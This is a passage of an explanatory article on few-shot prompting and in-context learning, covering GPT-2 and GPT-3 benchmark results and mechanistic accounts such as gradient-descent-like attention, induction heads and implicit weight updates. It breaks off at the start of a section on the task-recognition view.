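# Few-shot prompting and in-context learning as task specification after GPT-3

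## How tasks were specified before GPT-3, and what its 2020 paper changed

Few-shot prompting means including a few worked examples of a task, called demonstrations, in a language model's input text, called the prompt, so that the model performs the task. To translate an English phrase into French, for example, a user writes several other English phrases with their French translations, then adds the new phrase for the model to translate. This requires no retraining. When a model does a task better because of what its prompt contains, researchers call this in-context learning, though the term doesn't settle whether the model has learned anything new.

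Few-shot prompting became widely known when Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested it on more than two dozen benchmarks without training it for any of them, and on a few it matched or beat systems built for that one benchmark. The results bore on the older problem of task specification, which is how to tell a machine-learning system which task to do and what counts as doing it. Until then, people had usually done this with a large collection of labelled data.

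### Language models and how they train

A language model gives probabilities for the next piece of a text, based on everything before it. The pieces are tokens, which are often whole words and often parts of words; for GPT-3 a token comes to about 0.7 of a word on average. For a text of n tokens, the probability of the whole is a product of such predictions:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

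The bar means "given". To produce text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The same process that finishes a sentence can therefore answer a question, if an answer is the likely continuation.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers inside the model that training sets. At each position in existing text, the training procedure takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next and computes a loss, −log p. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The procedure then shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and each shift is called a gradient update. A model that has had only this kind of training is a base model. The weights stay fixed after training, so a prompt affects what the model produces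 without changing the model.

### How a labelled dataset defined a task

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a piece of writing is favourable or unfavourable. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard dataset for this task, consists of labelled film reviews. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) used a version with two labels, "positive" and "negative", and with 6,920 reviews for training, 872 for trying out settings and 1,821 for testing.

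The developer feeds in a review, computes the loss from the probability the model gives to the correct label, and updates the weights. For a review labeled "positive", the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives a probability of 0.1. After enough rounds, the model should label unfamiliar reviews well, and the developer uses the test reviews to measure how well.

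In this procedure the labels, rather than a written definition, specify what counts as a favourable review, and they reflect whatever conventions the labellers followed. If the labellers gave the label "positive" to a review that praises the actors and pans the script, then that is the right answer, more or less by definition, and a model that answers "negative" is marked wrong. The loss function completes the specification by determining which errors are penalised and how heavily.

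By the time of GPT-3, developers usually took a language model already trained on a broad body of text and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on labelled data for their task. Fine-tuning worked very well, but Brown and colleagues had several objections to it. One was that a strong result typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and each new task needed a new set. For a task like critiquing a short story, such a set would be hard to collect.

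"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also raised the concern that a large model could learn misleading patterns from narrow data. If the favourable reviews in a dataset happened to mention one popular actor more often, a model could raise its score by relying on the actor's name. It would do well on test reviews from the same source but badly on others, so the benchmark score would overstate its grasp of the task. People, by contrast, need only a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples for most language tasks.

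### Tasks written as text

Before GPT-3, researchers had already specified tasks partly in words rather than through the dataset alone. McCann and colleagues recast ten tasks, together called decaNLP, as questions, each with a context and an answer. For translation, the context is an English sentence and the question is "What is the translation from English to German?" For sentiment, the context is the review and the question includes both permitted answers. They trained one network on all ten datasets together, with no task-specific components, so the question was the only explicit indication of the task.

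The network usually classified a review as positive or negative by copying one of those words from the question. After training, the researchers replaced the two words with "happy" and "angry", or with "supportive" and "unsupportive", and performance dropped only a little. A user could therefore change the labels by editing the question. The network also scored 82.1% on Amazon reviews and 80.8% on Yelp reviews without training on either.

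Still, most of the specification came from labelled training examples, as it always had. The network could respond to a question about sentiment because it had trained on thousands of labelled reviews paired with a similar question, and some of the other tasks had hundreds of thousands of labelled examples each. Sharing one network among ten tasks also lowered some scores. The sentiment score fell slightly, from 88.1% for a network trained on that task alone to 86.4%, while the translation score fell from 25.5 to 13.7 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations that runs from 0 to 100.

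In 2019 Radford, Wu and colleagues tried to do without the labelled data. Their paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and the direct predecessor of GPT-3. They reasoned that a system for one task estimates p(output | input), but a system for many tasks should estimate p(output | input, task), because it has to give different outputs for the same input depending on what the user wants. Earlier designs had often built the task into the architecture, with separate components for separate tasks. Following McCann and colleagues, Radford and colleagues instead wrote the task as text. A translation example became a single string containing the words "translate to french", then the English, then the French, which a language model can train on like any other text.

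Radford and colleagues then argued that nobody needs to mark which part of the string is the answer. Supervised training scores a model's predictions only on the answer, while ordinary language modelling scores them on every token, including the answer's. A model that predicted the whole string as well as possible would therefore predict the answer as well as possible. They granted that this was a toy argument, and that in their preliminary experiments models learned much more slowly this way than from explicit supervision. Outside the toy setting, the approach depends on whether ordinary text contains tasks together with their solutions.

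GPT-2's training text came from about 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and upvoted. Some of these pages quote a remark in French and then translate it. News sites, forums and fan pages also contain questions with answers and long posts with summaries. To predict such text well, a model has to produce the translation or summary at the right place, whether or not anyone wrote the text to teach those tasks.

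Summarisation shows most clearly how this kind of prompt worked. "TL;DR:" is internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", and writers put it before a short version of a long text. Radford and colleagues appended it to news articles, let GPT-2 continue for 100 tokens, and kept the first three sentences. The output averaged 21.4 on ROUGE, which scores overlap with human summaries. Without the hint, the average was 6.4 points lower, at 15.0. The hint could only have changed what kind of text the model treated as likely to come next. It led the model to summarise but could not improve its limited skill at summarising, and the results were poor. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the model often confused details such as how many cars a crash involved.

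GPT-2's prompts also contained worked examples, which later accounts tend to omit. For translation, Radford and colleagues filled the prompt with pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", ended it with an English sentence and an equals sign, and took the model's continuation as the translation. The model scored 5 BLEU into French and 11.5 into English, compared with 33.5 into English for the best system trained without paired sentences. For factual questions, they began the prompt with sample questions and answers, and the model answered 4.1% correctly on the Natural Questions benchmark. In its announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI attributed results like these to "prompting the trained model in the right way" and conceded that specialised systems still did better.

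### The design of the GPT-3 study

Brown and colleagues used the same method with a larger model. Language models had grown from about 100 million parameters to 17 billion in a couple of years, and their prediction loss had fallen smoothly with size. The team reasoned that in-context learning might improve in the same way, since it depends on how many skills and patterns a model has absorbed. They trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest is GPT-3. Most of the training text came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a large scrape of the web. The rest came from books, Wikipedia and an enlarged version of GPT-2's training set.

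They describe the approach as using a model's text input "as a form of task specification". The user conditions the model on an instruction, some demonstrations or both, and the model completes further instances of the task by predicting what comes next. They tested three conditions:

- **Zero-shot:** the prompt contains a description of the task in ordinary language and no demonstration.
- **One-shot:** it contains a description and one demonstration.
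- **Few-shot:** it contains as many demonstrations as fit, usually 10 to 100, with or without a description.

The context window, the longest text that a model can take into account at once, limits the number of demonstrations. GPT-3's window is 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words, and the description, the demonstrations, the new input and the answer must all fit within it.

Before GPT-3, writers applied "zero-shot" to any method without gradient updates, even when the prompt contained examples, as GPT-2's did. Brown and colleagues redefined "zero-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot" by the number of demonstrations in the prompt. They kept "learning" in the name of every condition while stating that no weights change in any of them.

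Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, give the procedure a compact form. Call the model M, the new input x and the possible answers Y. The context C consists of an optional instruction I and k demonstrations, each one an input and its answer written out by some template s:

C = { I, s(x₁, y₁), …, s(xₖ, yₖ) }

The prediction is the candidate answer that the model scores highest when it processes the context and the new input together. To classify a film review, for example, the context might contain twenty labelled reviews, and the system compares the probabilities that the model gives to "positive" and "negative" after the new review. Fine-tuning would have used those twenty labels to change the model, but prompting only puts them in the context, which the next user can replace.

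The GPT-3 paper did away with task-specific training and the need for thousands of examples, but it still used labelled data. For each test item, the researchers drew demonstrations at random from the benchmark's training set, if it had one, and checked the model's answer against the benchmark's labels. For some tasks, they also tried several numbers of demonstrations on development data and kept the number that worked best.

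"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" does not treat an instruction alone as the natural way to state a task. It calls the zero-shot condition "unfairly hard" in some cases, because a wrong answer may reflect a vague request. Its example is a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash. A person could reasonably ask which columns the table should have and whose records belong in it. A single finished table would answer much of that.

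### LAMBADA and the missing instruction

The LAMBADA benchmark is unusually useful for distinguishing the effects of a vague request from the limits of a model's ability. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) collected narrative passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone, to test whether a model can keep track of a broad context. None of the language models they tried exceeded 1% accuracy.

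By 2019 GPT-2 reached 52.7%. Radford and colleagues inspected its errors and found that most of the predicted words were valid continuations of the sentence but could not end it. For example, where the right answer was a name, the model might predict a word that leads on to a longer sentence. Such a prediction is not a mistake in next-word prediction, but the task also requires that exactly one word remain and that it end the sentence, and nothing in the passage states this rule. Radford and colleagues raised the score to 63.2% by adding a filter that barred common function words as answers, which in effect put the missing part of the task specification into code outside the model.

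Brown and colleagues specified the task in the prompt by rewriting each passage with a blank in place of its last word, followed by an arrow and the word that fills the blank. In one example, Alice visits her friend, whose name is left blank, and "Bob" follows the arrow. The prompt gives several passages in this form and then one with nothing after its arrow, so the likely continuation becomes a single word that fits the blank.

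On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% one-shot and 86.4% few-shot. The best earlier result was 68.0%. The zero-shot score is not quite comparable with the other two, because the researchers used the plain passage without the blank and arrow. The one-shot and few-shot prompts differ only in the number of demonstrations, and accuracy rises by about 14 points between them. One demonstration was worse than none at every model size. The researchers suggest that the models need several demonstrations to recognise the pattern, which seems right, because a blank and arrow seen only once could be a quirk of one passage.

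It seems likely that GPT-3 already had most of its ability to follow a story and that the few filled-in blanks only supplied the rule about the last word. But the demonstrations helped only models large enough to use them. In the smallest of the eight models, the fill-in-the-blank format lowered accuracy by almost 20 points.

LAMBADA is imperfect evidence because a sizeable minority of its passages seem to have been in GPT-3's training text. But when Brown and colleagues removed every passage with a suspicious overlap and scored GPT-3 on the rest, the result was within half a point of the original.

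### Successes and failures on other benchmarks

The scores below, all from Brown and colleagues, describe a base model from 2020. They matter now for the differences between conditions and the gap between the model and the fine-tuned systems of the time. All are percentages except the translation scores, which are in BLEU.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned or supervised systems |
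|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 from memory; 68.0 with document search |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 from memory |
| Romanian-to-English translation | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| Winograd schemas (what a pronoun refers to) | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 90.1 |
| SuperGLUE (eight language-understanding tasks) | – | – | 71.8 | 69.0 BERT-Large; 89.0 best |
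| WiC (one of the eight) | – | – | 49.4 | 69.6 BERT-Large; 76.1 best |

GPT-3 did especially well on TriviaQA, where it had to answer questions without consulting any documents. With no demonstrations, it beat T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the benchmark's questions, and also a version of T5-11B with extra training geared to question answering. With demonstrations, it beat a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents for the answer.

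On Natural Questions, demonstrations doubled GPT-3's score but still left it almost 7 points below the fine-tuned T5-11B. Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of the questions and answers may have been unfamiliar to the model, which would explain the large gain from examples. They also suggest that GPT-3 may not have retained the very detailed Wikipedia facts that the questions tend to be about. If so, the examples helped with the style but could not supply the missing facts, since a demonstration about one fact doesn't help the model recall another.

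SuperGLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks that researchers used to compare systems by their average score. With 32 demonstrations per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, a widely used model, averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on the benchmark's 125,000 training examples. In a separate comparison across prompt lengths, GPT-3 outscored BERT-Large with fewer than eight demonstrations per task. GPT-3 needed far less labelled data, but the comparison was uneven because it had more than 500 times as many parameters as BERT-Large. The best fine-tuned system scored 89.0, still 17 points ahead of GPT-3. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, so their results cannot show how much performance it lost by being prompted rather than fine-tuned.

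GPT-3's scores varied widely around this average. On COPA, a SuperGLUE task about causes and effects, it scored 92.0%, close to the leader. On WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, when guessing yields 50%. The researchers tried several phrasings and none worked well. Unlike the failure on LAMBADA, a failure like this is ambiguous. Perhaps no one had found a prompt that conveyed the task, or perhaps GPT-3 could not do it however it was described.

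Brown and colleagues lean towards a defect in the model as the explanation. GPT-3 was also weak at other tasks that involve comparing two passages, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. It processes text from left to right, whereas BERT-type models read text in both directions. Brown and colleagues suspect that this makes comparison harder for GPT-3, but they ran no experiment to confirm it. Whatever the cause, 32 demonstrations in the prompt did not convey to GPT-3 what fine-tuning had conveyed to a far smaller model.

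Elsewhere the examples made no difference at all. On the Winograd schemas GPT-3 scored within a point and a half of 89% in every condition. Presumably the format already made the task plain and there was nothing left to specify. (The score itself carries an asterisk, because 132 of the 273 items turned up in the training text in another format.)

GPT-3 could write news articles, but a first sentence alone was not enough to specify that kind of document. The model often treated the sentence as a tweet and continued with replies and follow-up tweets. When the researchers instead provided three complete news articles, followed by the title and subtitle of a fourth, it reliably produced short articles. American readers who had to tell these articles from human-written ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

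Test items that also appear in the training text can inflate scores in a study like this one. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the benchmarks from the data before training, but a bug left some overlaps in, and retraining would have cost too much. They instead rescored each benchmark on only the items with no detectable overlap, and most scores barely changed. They flagged two benchmarks, including the Winograd schemas, where they found some evidence of inflation, and withheld results on several others that were almost entirely in the training text. They could not rule out that the items without overlap were easier, which would hide an effect of memorisation.

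In combined results from 42 benchmarks, larger models did better in the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot conditions, and few-shot scores rose faster with size than zero-shot scores. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" took this as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning, but warned that the combined score was not a rigorous measure.

### Learning a task or recognising one

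Despite the word "learners" in their title, Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompts. They described two loops. In the outer loop, training on a huge body of text gives the model a broad set of skills and pattern-recognition abilities. In the inner loop, which runs each time the model processes a prompt, it uses these to "adapt to or recognize the desired task". They explain in a footnote that their terms are meant to be neutral about whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognises a pattern from its training.

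In its section on limitations, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes a spectrum of ways a model might use the demonstrations in a prompt. At one end, the training text contained demonstrations just like them. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts a general skill such as question answering to a particular style. At the far end, it learns a new skill. The paper suggests that GPT-3's place on this spectrum varies with the task. It argues that translation must have been learned in training, and the Romanian results support this, because one pair of sentences nearly doubled the score but is too little to teach the language. It considers unscrambling letters and using invented words more likely to be learned from the prompt. It adds that it is also unclear how much humans learn from scratch and how much they draw from earlier demonstrations.

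Benchmark scores like those they reported cannot show whether a model learns a task from the prompt or only recognises it, because both accounts predict a rise from zero-shot to few-shot. In a survey of the research that followed, Dong and colleagues still described the underlying mechanism as unclear. The accounts differ on what a demonstration has to contain. If the model learns the task from the prompt, a demonstration is a small piece of training data, and a wrong answer in it should teach the wrong thing. If the model only has to recognise the task, a wrong answer might do little harm, and a well-chosen phrase might replace the examples altogether.

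## The view that examples in the prompt teach the model a task

In one view of few-shot prompting, the examples in the prompt are a small training set, and the model learns from them without changing its weights. GPT-3's scores on translation and trivia are weak evidence for this view because the model could have learned both skills from its training text. Tasks that the training text probably did not contain provide better evidence, as do later experiments in which researchers trained small networks to learn mathematical functions from examples in their input.

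### Learning how to learn

Brown and colleagues called their general method meta-learning, an older term for training a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. They used the term for both the outer loop, which is training, and the inner loop, which is processing a prompt. They used "in-context learning" for the inner loop alone. The inner loop changes only the activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes from its input.

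GPT-3 was not explicitly trained to adapt to examples. But Brown and colleagues point out that a single passage of training text sometimes repeats one small task. A web page might list a dozen sums with their answers, or misspelled words with their corrections. A model that adapts after the first few lines will predict the rest better, which lowers its loss, so gradient updates will favour the weights that make it adapt. If this is right, a few-shot prompt is an artificial version of such a page.

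This explains why a language model would adapt to its input, but not how. A model could do well on the page of sums just by recognising it as a page of sums. To find out whether GPT-3 could also learn a new task from examples, the researchers needed tasks it was unlikely to have seen in training.

### Unscrambling words

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" introduced five types of word puzzle. Each type used 10,000 common words of 5 to 14 letters, distorted according to a rule, and GPT-3 had to recover the originals. A few-shot prompt contained 100 solved examples, each written as a distorted word, an equals sign and the answer. The scores are percentages of words recovered.

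| Puzzle | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove random symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Anagram with the first two and last two letters in place | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Uncycle the letters | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram with only the first and last letters in place | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
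| Reverse the letters | stcejbo → objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", because it could rarely do them without examples and because text like this is unlikely to occur in the training data. They added that they could not be certain about the training data.

The pattern of improvement supports this view. Romanian translation gained almost nothing after the first example, but scores on the word puzzles kept rising, and on symbol removal larger models gained more from each additional example. The puzzles are also harder than they look because GPT-3 receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to work out the spelling inside each token. For the anagrams, it must also search for a real word that fits.

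Still, much of what GPT-3 needed for these puzzles must have come from training. A single solved puzzle raised accuracy on symbol removal from 8.3% to 45.4%, and one pair of strings can hardly teach a model how thousands of English words are spelled. The prompt more plausibly supplied the rule, while the knowledge of spelling came from training. Even the rule may not have been new, since people do write words with stray symbols between the letters. The team's search for overlaps between test items and training text ignored punctuation, so it couldn't show whether the training text contained such words. The search was more informative for the anagrams and reversals, where the overlaps were mostly palindromes and trivial cases, such as "kayak = kayak".

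The reversal result is hard for the learning account to explain. The rule is easier to state than those of the other tasks, and 100 examples make it clear, yet no model of any size could apply it. The inner loop did not give GPT-3 an operation that it couldn't already perform on its tokens.

The researchers also tried made-up words. They defined a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, for example, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence about playing one at home. It also produced a past tense for "screeg", a verb meaning to swing a sword at something, though "We screeghed at each other" is a little odd. GPT-3 can only have learned the meanings of these words from the prompt. But using a new word after reading its definition is a general skill, and ordinary text provides plenty of practice in it. The evidence is also limited to a handful of completions, with no measured test.

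### Arithmetic

With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. Accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and to 9 or 10% with five.

Because GPT-3 was trained on much of the web, Brown and colleagues checked whether it might have seen the answers to their three-digit arithmetic problems. They searched the training data for the problems, written either with symbols or with the words "plus" and "minus", and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, far too few to explain the scores. GPT-3's mistakes also looked like errors in calculation, since it often failed to carry a 1.

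This is good evidence that GPT-3 computed its answers, at least in part, but weaker evidence that the prompt taught it to do so. The search covered only particular problems, and a model can learn addition from other sums. GPT-3 did much better at arithmetic without examples than any of the smaller models did with them, which suggests that most of the ability came from pretraining. The examples did raise its scores, but the researchers said only that adaptation to the task "or at the very least recognition of the task" seemed to matter.

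### Learning a function from a prompt

Nobody can say for certain which tasks were in GPT-3's training data. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by training a model on data they controlled completely. They used a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT-3, with 9.5 million parameters, and trained it on numbers instead of text.

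Each training prompt used a different linear function, which multiplied each of the 20 numbers in an input by a fixed weight and added the results. The researchers drew the weights at random and computed the function's output for several random inputs. They trained the transformer to predict each output from the input-output pairs before it, and repeated this for 32 million prompts. Then they froze the model and gave it examples of functions that were not in its training data.

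Least squares, the standard method for such a problem, finds the weights that best fit the examples. Without noise, 20 examples determine the 20 weights exactly, so least squares makes no error. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero would give an error of about 1.

The model must have used the examples to work out a function that was new to it, rather than recalling one from training. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the closest of the 32 million weight lists from training would have given an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times larger than the model's. They also trained a model on only 10,000 weight lists, and it did about as well as the original, even though the closest of those lists would have given an error of about 0.5.

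The result extended beyond linear functions. The team trained other transformers on small neural networks and on decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. Given 100 examples, the transformer could predict the outputs of trees it had not seen before, while standard tree-learning algorithms did much worse.

This is the clearest case of learning from a prompt, though training had already narrowed the task. In the linear experiment, every training prompt used a linear function, so the model only had to identify which linear function the examples came from. That fits meta-learning very well, since the outer loop, training, supplied a method and the inner loop applied it to new data in the prompt.

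This can be called learning even though no weights change. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) observe that an in-context learner, like any learning algorithm, takes in a set of examples and returns predictions for new inputs. Least squares doesn't change when someone runs it on new data either. The transformer is unusual because it acquired its algorithm through training.

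### How attention can carry out a step of gradient descent

One proposal is that the algorithm the network acquired is gradient descent, the same procedure of repeated slight corrections used to train it. A small example shows how a network could do this without changing its own weights.

Suppose a prompt gives two examples, x₁ = (1, 0) with y₁ = 2 and x₂ = (0, 1) with y₂ = 3, and asks for the output at x = (1, 1). The learner predicts w·x, which means multiplying the matching entries of w and x and adding the results. Half the summed squared error on the examples is

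L(w) = ½ [ (w·x₁ − 2)² + (w·x₂ − 3)² ]

and its gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase, is

(w·x₁ − 2) x₁ + (w·x₂ − 3) x₂.

At w = (0, 0) the gradient is (−2, −3). A step of size 1 in the opposite direction gives w = (2, 3), and the prediction for (1, 1) is 2 + 3 = 5.

The same prediction can be written without mentioning w. After the step, w equals y₁x₁ + y₂x₂, so

w·x = y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) = 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5.

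This sum has the form of attention, the part of a transformer that lets one position in the input draw on others. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers called a key, a query and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token in the context to get a score, then multiplies each value by its score and adds up the results. If the keys are x₁ and x₂, the values are 2 and 3, and the query is (1, 1), the output is 5. This is the same prediction that a gradient step would have led to, but the network never stored w as a set of weights.

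The match with gradient descent is exact only for linear attention, which leaves out softmax. Language models normally use this function to turn the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With softmax, the two equal scores in this example would each become one half, and the output would be 2.5.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out this correspondence in general and then checked whether training would find it. They trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size, and after a simple rescaling, its weights matched the ones they had constructed by hand. The two also went wrong together. When the researchers fed in larger numbers than the layer had seen in training, its errors grew just as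 those of gradient descent did.

One step is a crude method, however, and the example above makes it look better than it is. If the second pair is instead x₂ = (1, 1) and y₂ = 5, which fits the same function, the step predicts 2 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 12 for the query (1, 1), even though the prompt contains the right answer, 5. The inputs overlap, and the sum counts their shared part twice. Garg and colleagues had tried a baseline equivalent to this one-step estimate, up to a scaling factor, and their transformer did far better.

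Deeper networks can take more gradient steps, one per layer. The deeper networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and the team could match them only with a modified gradient descent that also transforms the inputs. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer can carry out either a gradient step or an update of ridge regression, a variant of least squares that penalises large weights. But when they trained a 16-layer transformer on noiseless problems, its predictions were closest to those of ordinary least squares and clearly further from those of one gradient step. The best-fitting algorithm changed with the depth of the network and the noise in the data.

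These experiments support the claim that training can produce a network that runs some effective learning algorithm on its input better than they support the claim that transformers learn by gradient descent, which is too specific even for regression. Akyürek and colleagues also found preliminary signs that the network runs a learning algorithm, since they could use its later activations to recover the weights of the function being learned.

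### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) makes a different proposal, based on patterns in text. Attention layers contain several units called heads, each with its own keys, queries and values. The paper describes pairs of heads in different layers that together continue a repeated pattern. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, they raise the probability of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they make "sat on the mat" more likely.

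A head in an earlier layer marks each token with information about the token before it. The induction head, in a later layer, then attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current one and copies that token into the prediction. This can work even if the two tokens never appeared together in the training text, so in this limited sense an induction head learns an association from the prompt.

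Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, including in large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a direct test on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models artificial token sequences with a hidden structure and then switched off the induction heads. The two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

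That is causal evidence from language models, which the regression experiments lack. But the test used sequences whose patterns repeat within the prompt, and many few-shot tasks are different. To turn "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably", a model has to produce a word that isn't in its prompt, so literal copying isn't enough. Either induction heads can match patterns more abstract than repeated tokens, or other parts of the network account for much of the model's success on such tasks.

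Copying may also be part of more elaborate learning. Von Oswald and colleagues first put each input and its output into a single token, unlike ordinary prompts. When they used separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to join each pair in its first layer and then performed about as well as one step of gradient descent. Training text seems to affect how readily these circuits form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that they form more slowly when contexts are longer, and suggests that text that clusters related items may help by shortening the distance between them.

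### Do language models trained on text work this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the regression experiments used models trained differently from language models. Garg, von Oswald, Akyürek and their colleagues trained networks on the same kind of prompt they later tested, a series of inputs and outputs followed by a query. Language models train on ordinary text, which has no such fixed structure. A transformer can have weights that implement gradient descent, but this doesn't show that training on text produces them.

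The hand-built weights also look different from real ones. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's own matrices have far fewer entries near zero. In GPT-J, another language model, the ability to classify news stories from examples stayed roughly constant during a part of training when the weights kept changing, so it can't depend on one special setting of the weights.

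Shen and colleagues also compared how in-context learning and gradient descent behave. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but LLaMA's output changed with the order of the examples in its prompt. It was even more sensitive to order than versions of gradient descent that process examples in sequence. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA on the same few demonstrations from its prompts and compared the ten most likely tokens under each method. These differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the examples in different orders.

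Fine-tuning on so few examples generally worked worse than prompting. On the news task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. The researchers suggest that a prompted model may recognise the task and use what it has already learned.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning by gradient descent. They are weaker evidence against the broader claim that the model learns from the examples in its prompt, because a learning algorithm can be sensitive to order, and fine-tuning a large model on eight examples is a poor standard for what can be learned from them. Shen and colleagues concede that the universal equivalence they argued against may be too strong a hypothesis. They also could not test every part of the network that might contain a smaller learner.

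Later theory narrows the gap between the two kinds of training. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained only to predict the next token must learn to adapt to its context, with no need for prompts made of example pairs. Documents differ in their statistics, so as the model processes more of a document, it can better infer what kind of document it is and predict the rest. Their experiments on artificial data support this argument.

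But they use "in-context learning" to mean that predictions improve as the context grows, which is a weaker requirement than mastering a new task. They also say that a model's performance on any task in a prompt depends on the collection of tasks it was trained on. That fits the rival, Bayesian account, in which examples are evidence about which familiar task the model has been given. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) treats how far a task can depart from the training tasks before in-context learning fails as an open research question. It also describes the experimental findings as often contradictory, because they are sensitive to the details of the set-up.

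### The prompt as a temporary change of weights

Other work has returned to the comparison with fine-tuning and made it exact. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and in each block attention feeds into a small ordinary network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training* that removing the context from a block leaves its output exactly the same if the small network's weights are changed in a particular way.

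The proof is short in the simplest case. Let W be the first weight matrix of the small network, a the output of attention without the context, and a′ its output with the context. The change is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), so (W + ΔW)a = Wa′, and everything after that point in the block is the same as if the context were there. The change has rank one, meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. The computer never makes this change. It is a second description of the same calculation.

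The result is very general, which limits what it can prove. It holds for any prompt, including one without examples, and for any weights, including those of an untrained network, which can't make use of examples. Dherin and colleagues also describe the changes that accumulate token by token as a kind of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way. The change also depends on the query, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all later inputs. Dherin and colleagues showed that a single fixed change can approximate the query-specific ones, but only for a one-block transformer trained on linear regression.

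Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extend the result to the block designs of current models, and *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends it to every token position and every block. Evidence of learning still has to come from what the changes accomplish, not from the identity itself.

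Dherin and colleagues ran much the same comparison as Shen and colleagues and got the opposite result. They gave a transformer examples of a linear function in its prompt, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. The error fell similarly with both methods, and the weight changes implied by the prompt pointed in nearly the same direction as the fine-tuning updates. But their transformer had been trained on linear regression, while Shen and colleagues used a model trained on text. The original claim was about models trained on text, and the agreement with fine-tuning has not yet been shown in that kind of model.

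## The view that the prompt picks out a task the model already knows

A few sentence pairs are too little to teach a language, yet they raised GPT-3's translation scores in both French and Romanian. Its French-to-English score rose from 21.2 BLEU with no examples to 33.7 with one and 39.2 with 64, though Brown and colleagues estimate that even 64 pairs fill no more than a page or two. The model much more likely learned French from its training data, in which 7% of the words were in languages other than English.

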